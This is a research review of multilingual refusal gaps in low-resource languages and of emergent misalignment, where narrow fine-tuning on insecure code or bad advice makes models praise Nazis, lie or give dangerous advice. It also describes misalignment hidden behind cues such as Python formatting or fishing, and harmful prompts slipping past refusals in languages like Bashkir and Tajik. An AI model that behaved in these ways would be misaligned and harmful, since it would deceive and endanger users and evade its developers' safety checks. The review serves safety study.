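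To test this explanation, the team trained a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts from the model's activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier detected harm, they strengthened the signal. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. This is the strongest evidence for the second explanation, since the model already contained the information needed for many refusals.

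It doesn't explain every failure. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in languages with different amounts of training text. The last column shows how distinct harmful and harmless prompts were inside the model (higher is more distinct).

| | Harmful prompts not refused | After adding the English signal | Distinctness |
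|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the English signal restored refusals almost fully in Belarusian but only partly in Bashkir and Tajik, where the model barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt. In those two languages, poor understanding and a missing trigger probably both contribute to the low refusal rate. Translation errors may also contribute, because Ivanova, who is not a native speaker, checked the machine translations using knowledge of related languages.

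Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal in Amharic and Swahili, where Oppong and colleagues found almost none in similar models. The two studies used different prompts and layers. Ivanova found that the signal for Bashkir peaked in later layers than the English signal, so measuring a single layer can miss it. Aziz and colleagues' prompts may also have been easier to separate. In the collection that they and Ivanova extended, the harmful prompts come from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so a model might distinguish them by topic without fully understanding what the user wants.

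### Larger models and better scoring

The internal studies all used fairly small models, and larger ones understand low-resource languages better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. Llama with 8 billion parameters averaged 3.93 in high-resource languages and 2.67 in low-resource ones, while the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 4.60 and 4.01. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that strong recent models keep much of their English safety performance in ten African languages, though even the best remain far from reliable. Separate models that developers use to filter harmful text did much worse in these languages than in English.

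Refusal rates can be nearly the same across high-resource languages. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of 190 kinds of harmful request in each of nine combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese, according to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026).

Better understanding does not always make a model safer. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested separately whether models understood derogatory expressions in Bangla and whether they repeated them. Letting models reason improved their understanding but also made them repeat more of the offensive words. Some models had appeared safe only because their tokenizers could not handle unusual spellings.

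Researchers can check for faulty scoring by comparing an AI judge's scores with those of people who read the language. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators reviewed 3,000 replies from a test of South Asian languages. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to detect large gaps but not small ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a similar check that government AI safety institutes ran in ten languages. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B with more than 6,000 translated prompts, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

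### Remedies

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500. The reported rates of harmful responses vary widely, even for the same model. Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 complied with 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, whereas Shen and colleagues reported harmful response rates of 25% to 38% for individual languages.

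The review groups the remedies into three kinds. The first is to improve the training data. For Hindi, Paul and colleagues found that 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The second is to change the training objective. Bu and colleagues rewarded a model for representing the same prompt similarly in different languages, so they didn't need example replies in each language. The third is to edit the model directly. Shin and Hwang copied layers important for safety from one model into a second model that was better at a low-resource language, which made the second model safer without lowering its scores on general tests.

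The best fix depends on the cause. If a model detects harm but doesn't refuse, a few examples may be enough, as in the experiment by Aziz and colleagues. If it barely understands the language, it probably needs more pretraining text in that language. Max Zhang and colleagues found that copying refusals from a stronger model raised the rate of harmful replies by up to 16.6 percentage points. They reduced this problem by removing ambiguous refusals from the training data.

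Lemofouet and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these methods on African languages, and that most tests are translations from English. Translated tests can miss local dangers. For example, Inuwa-Dutse found that, in Hausa, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b described toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would probably not reveal this mistake.

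## Narrow fine-tuning that changes answers to unrelated prompts

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its answers to unrelated prompts. This is the opposite of the problem that safe behavior learned from English chats often fails to reach other languages or tasks with tools. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned aligned models to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

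### The insecure-code experiment

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. In each example, a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the code should accept only a company's own web addresses. The code checks each address against a pattern in which a full stop can match any character, so an attacker could register a lookalike address that passes.

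The researchers then asked open questions, such as how to make money quickly. They also trained two control models, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One learned to give secure code in reply to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control model became broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on both the insecure code and whether the user had asked for it.

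The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The 6% figure is a better guide to how common the effect was. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight after seeing that they produced interesting answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) repeated the experiment on four models. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions for alignment from 0 to 100, and the table gives the averages.

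| | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores. For Qwen3, this harmless data caused about a third as large a drop as insecure code did, so comparing the fine-tuned model only with the original would exaggerate the effect of the insecure code.

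Many open models seem to resist this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of them, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on both kinds of code and had them complete 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did significantly worse after insecure code in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, but there is probably no firm size threshold. Li and colleagues trained four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, and their answers to ordinary chat prompts averaged 28 out of 100 for harmfulness.

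### Predicting which prompts change

Nobody had predicted emergent misalignment, but that doesn't make it unpredictable. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state *before* fine-tuning shows which prompts the training will affect. They selected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a small model had answered harmfully when told to be evil. They ran each prompt through the original model and recorded the activations in one layer at the prompt's last token. They did the same for the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the results to get a centre. If *a* is the list of activations for a prompt and *c* is the centre, the prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data is

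*d* = 1 − (*a* · *c*) / (|*a*| |*c*|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between *a* and *c*, treated as arrows. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

GPT-5.4 scored how harmful the models' answers were after fine-tuning, and the researchers compared the scores with these distances for 12 combinations of models and datasets. The datasets included insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The farther a prompt was from the fine-tuning data, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the later pattern was not just because distant prompts are harder to answer harmfully.

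The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the result from the layer that worked best, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did not group their prompts in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). In their tests on Qwen models, activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

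For the three bad-advice datasets, open-ended prompts such as "write me a poem" were closer to the fine-tuning data than restrictive ones such as a request for a translation. Open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, so open-endedness might have explained why distance predicted harmfulness. With the insecure-code data, distance was not linked to open-endedness but still predicted harmfulness, which strengthens the result.

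In one result for insecure code, however, more distant prompts got *more* harmful answers from Gemma 3 when the researchers measured straight-line distance instead of the angle. The prompts' activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but differed in length, so straight-line distance mostly captured length. This is a reasonable argument for using the angle, but Li and colleagues do not know why length was related to harmfulness. Anyone forecasting harmfulness would have to choose the measure before seeing the answers.

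Distance also did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a random token to the end could change the harmfulness of the answer considerably, but the correlation with distance was close to zero. A formula fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers was a better predictor, but it can't be calculated before training because it requires those answers.

### Stopping before the effect appears

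Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open models during fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8, and its answers on other subjects were still about as good as those of the model trained on secure code. After that, they got much worse. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, stopping early would have kept 75% and 87% of the skill.

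The researchers conclude that the effect comes from training for too long. But they counted a copy as safe if it did not differ significantly from the secure-code model, so a "safe" copy could still show a small effect. The early copy of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained model on prompts designed to provoke bad answers.

All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Early stopping could not preserve 90% of the skill in any of them without misalignment. Bad medical advice is already close to the test questions about harm and safety, so learning the task may be hard to separate from becoming misaligned.

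### Forecasting how far a behavior will spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular relationship between bad behavior in the trained subject and in others. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on subjects such as cooking and home repairs. If *p* is the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject and *q* the rate in another, then approximately

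Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice 16% of the time. If the medical rate were 84%, the cooking rate would be 34%.

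Much the same line fitted different models. When the researchers fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. This is good evidence that the spread follows a pattern. However, the method only partly forecasts the spread, because it requires other models already fine-tuned on the same subject and the new model's rate in that subject after training.

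Shorter training reduced the spread mostly by weakening the learning itself. That seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, but Mukherjee and colleagues trained on bad advice, not code, and the two studies agree on medical advice. Training only the last three layers worked better, because unsafe advice spread less even when its rate in the trained subject was the same. This was not true of sycophancy.

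In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict misalignment from the training data before any fine-tuning. They wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions, each asking whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure, such as deception, in a given model. A forecaster's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built forecaster that had learned from earlier fine-tuning runs scored 0.80 on new data and stronger models.

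Emergent misalignment is therefore partly predictable from the training data, but only if one knows from earlier cases what to look for. Chen and colleagues also measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used their forecaster to remove suspect training examples, models usually did better on these questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

### A new character or similar prompts?

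One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts a character that fits the training examples. During pretraining it learns to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects one of these, a helpful assistant. Someone who secretly supplies insecure code is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so fine-tuning on such code shifts the model towards a malicious character. Su, Zhou and colleagues defend a version of this account in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). The alternative explanation is that the model extends what it learned to prompts it represents similarly to the training examples.

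If fine-tuning gives a model a malicious character, the model should be malicious even on prompts far from the fine-tuning data, but if the learning spreads by similarity, fine-tuning should have little effect there. The distance results support the similarity account. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to act as an evil character, distance had no consistent relationship with harmfulness across four models. A character set by an instruction may behave differently from one learned in training, which weakens this comparison. In Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was also about the same whether the model was fine-tuned or instructed.

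Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that different kinds of narrow fine-tuning produce the same malicious character. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations associated with misaligned answers and remove it. In a version of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had produced the same character, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

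The character account is better at explaining *what* the models write. Nothing in a file of insecure code resembles praise for Nazis, so similarity between prompts can't explain why the answers take that form. Chen and colleagues' forecaster also supports this account. Its main signal was how strongly the training data pushed towards misbehavior of any kind, rather than how closely the data matched the failure in question. But their test averaged over 200 questions for each failure, so it doesn't show whether prompts less similar to the training data were less affected.

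Su and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained two models on answers written in the voice of an evil character, and two others on merely incorrect advice. Only the first pair became clearly malicious. But the evil answers were more malicious than the incorrect ones, so simple imitation would produce the same result.

A model fine-tuned on insecure code that was requested for a class can still give misaligned answers when ordinary questions are worded like its training requests. This weakens a control that once looked like the best evidence for the character account, since a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tested the control with questions that included a remark about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time and almost never to the plain versions.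 The secure-code model stayed near zero with both wordings. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

The two accounts can be combined. A model may learn something like a malicious character but express it mainly on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, which Dubiński and colleagues call a conditional persona. Fine-tuning also seems to have made GPT-4o worse at playing any character with nuance, so the change may not be a simple switch from one character to another. When Costa and Vicente had the model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, it chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

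### Spreading too little and spreading too far

Emergent misalignment is a behavior that spreads too far, whereas a model that refuses a request in English but not in Khmer has learned one that spreads too little. In both cases the training examples don't determine where the behavior should stop, but the remedies differ. More varied examples can help a behavior reach new prompts, as when OpenAI's rewards for good answers about health improved honesty in coding, though the same breadth is harmful if the behavior is bad.

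The two failures also require different tests. A developer can check whether refusals spread too little by trying more kinds of dangerous request. But a behavior that spreads too far can appear in answers on any topic, and in a form the training data never contained. For example, a developer checking a coding model would be unlikely to think of asking it about gender roles.

Dubiński and colleagues found that adding examples of good behavior on other subjects to the fine-tuning data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chats in a ratio of one to four. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when it was told to format its answers as Python text, 22.3% were misaligned.

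The cue can also be an everyday topic, such as fish. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After further training on 10,000 helpful chats, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, still about ten times the rate without that instruction.
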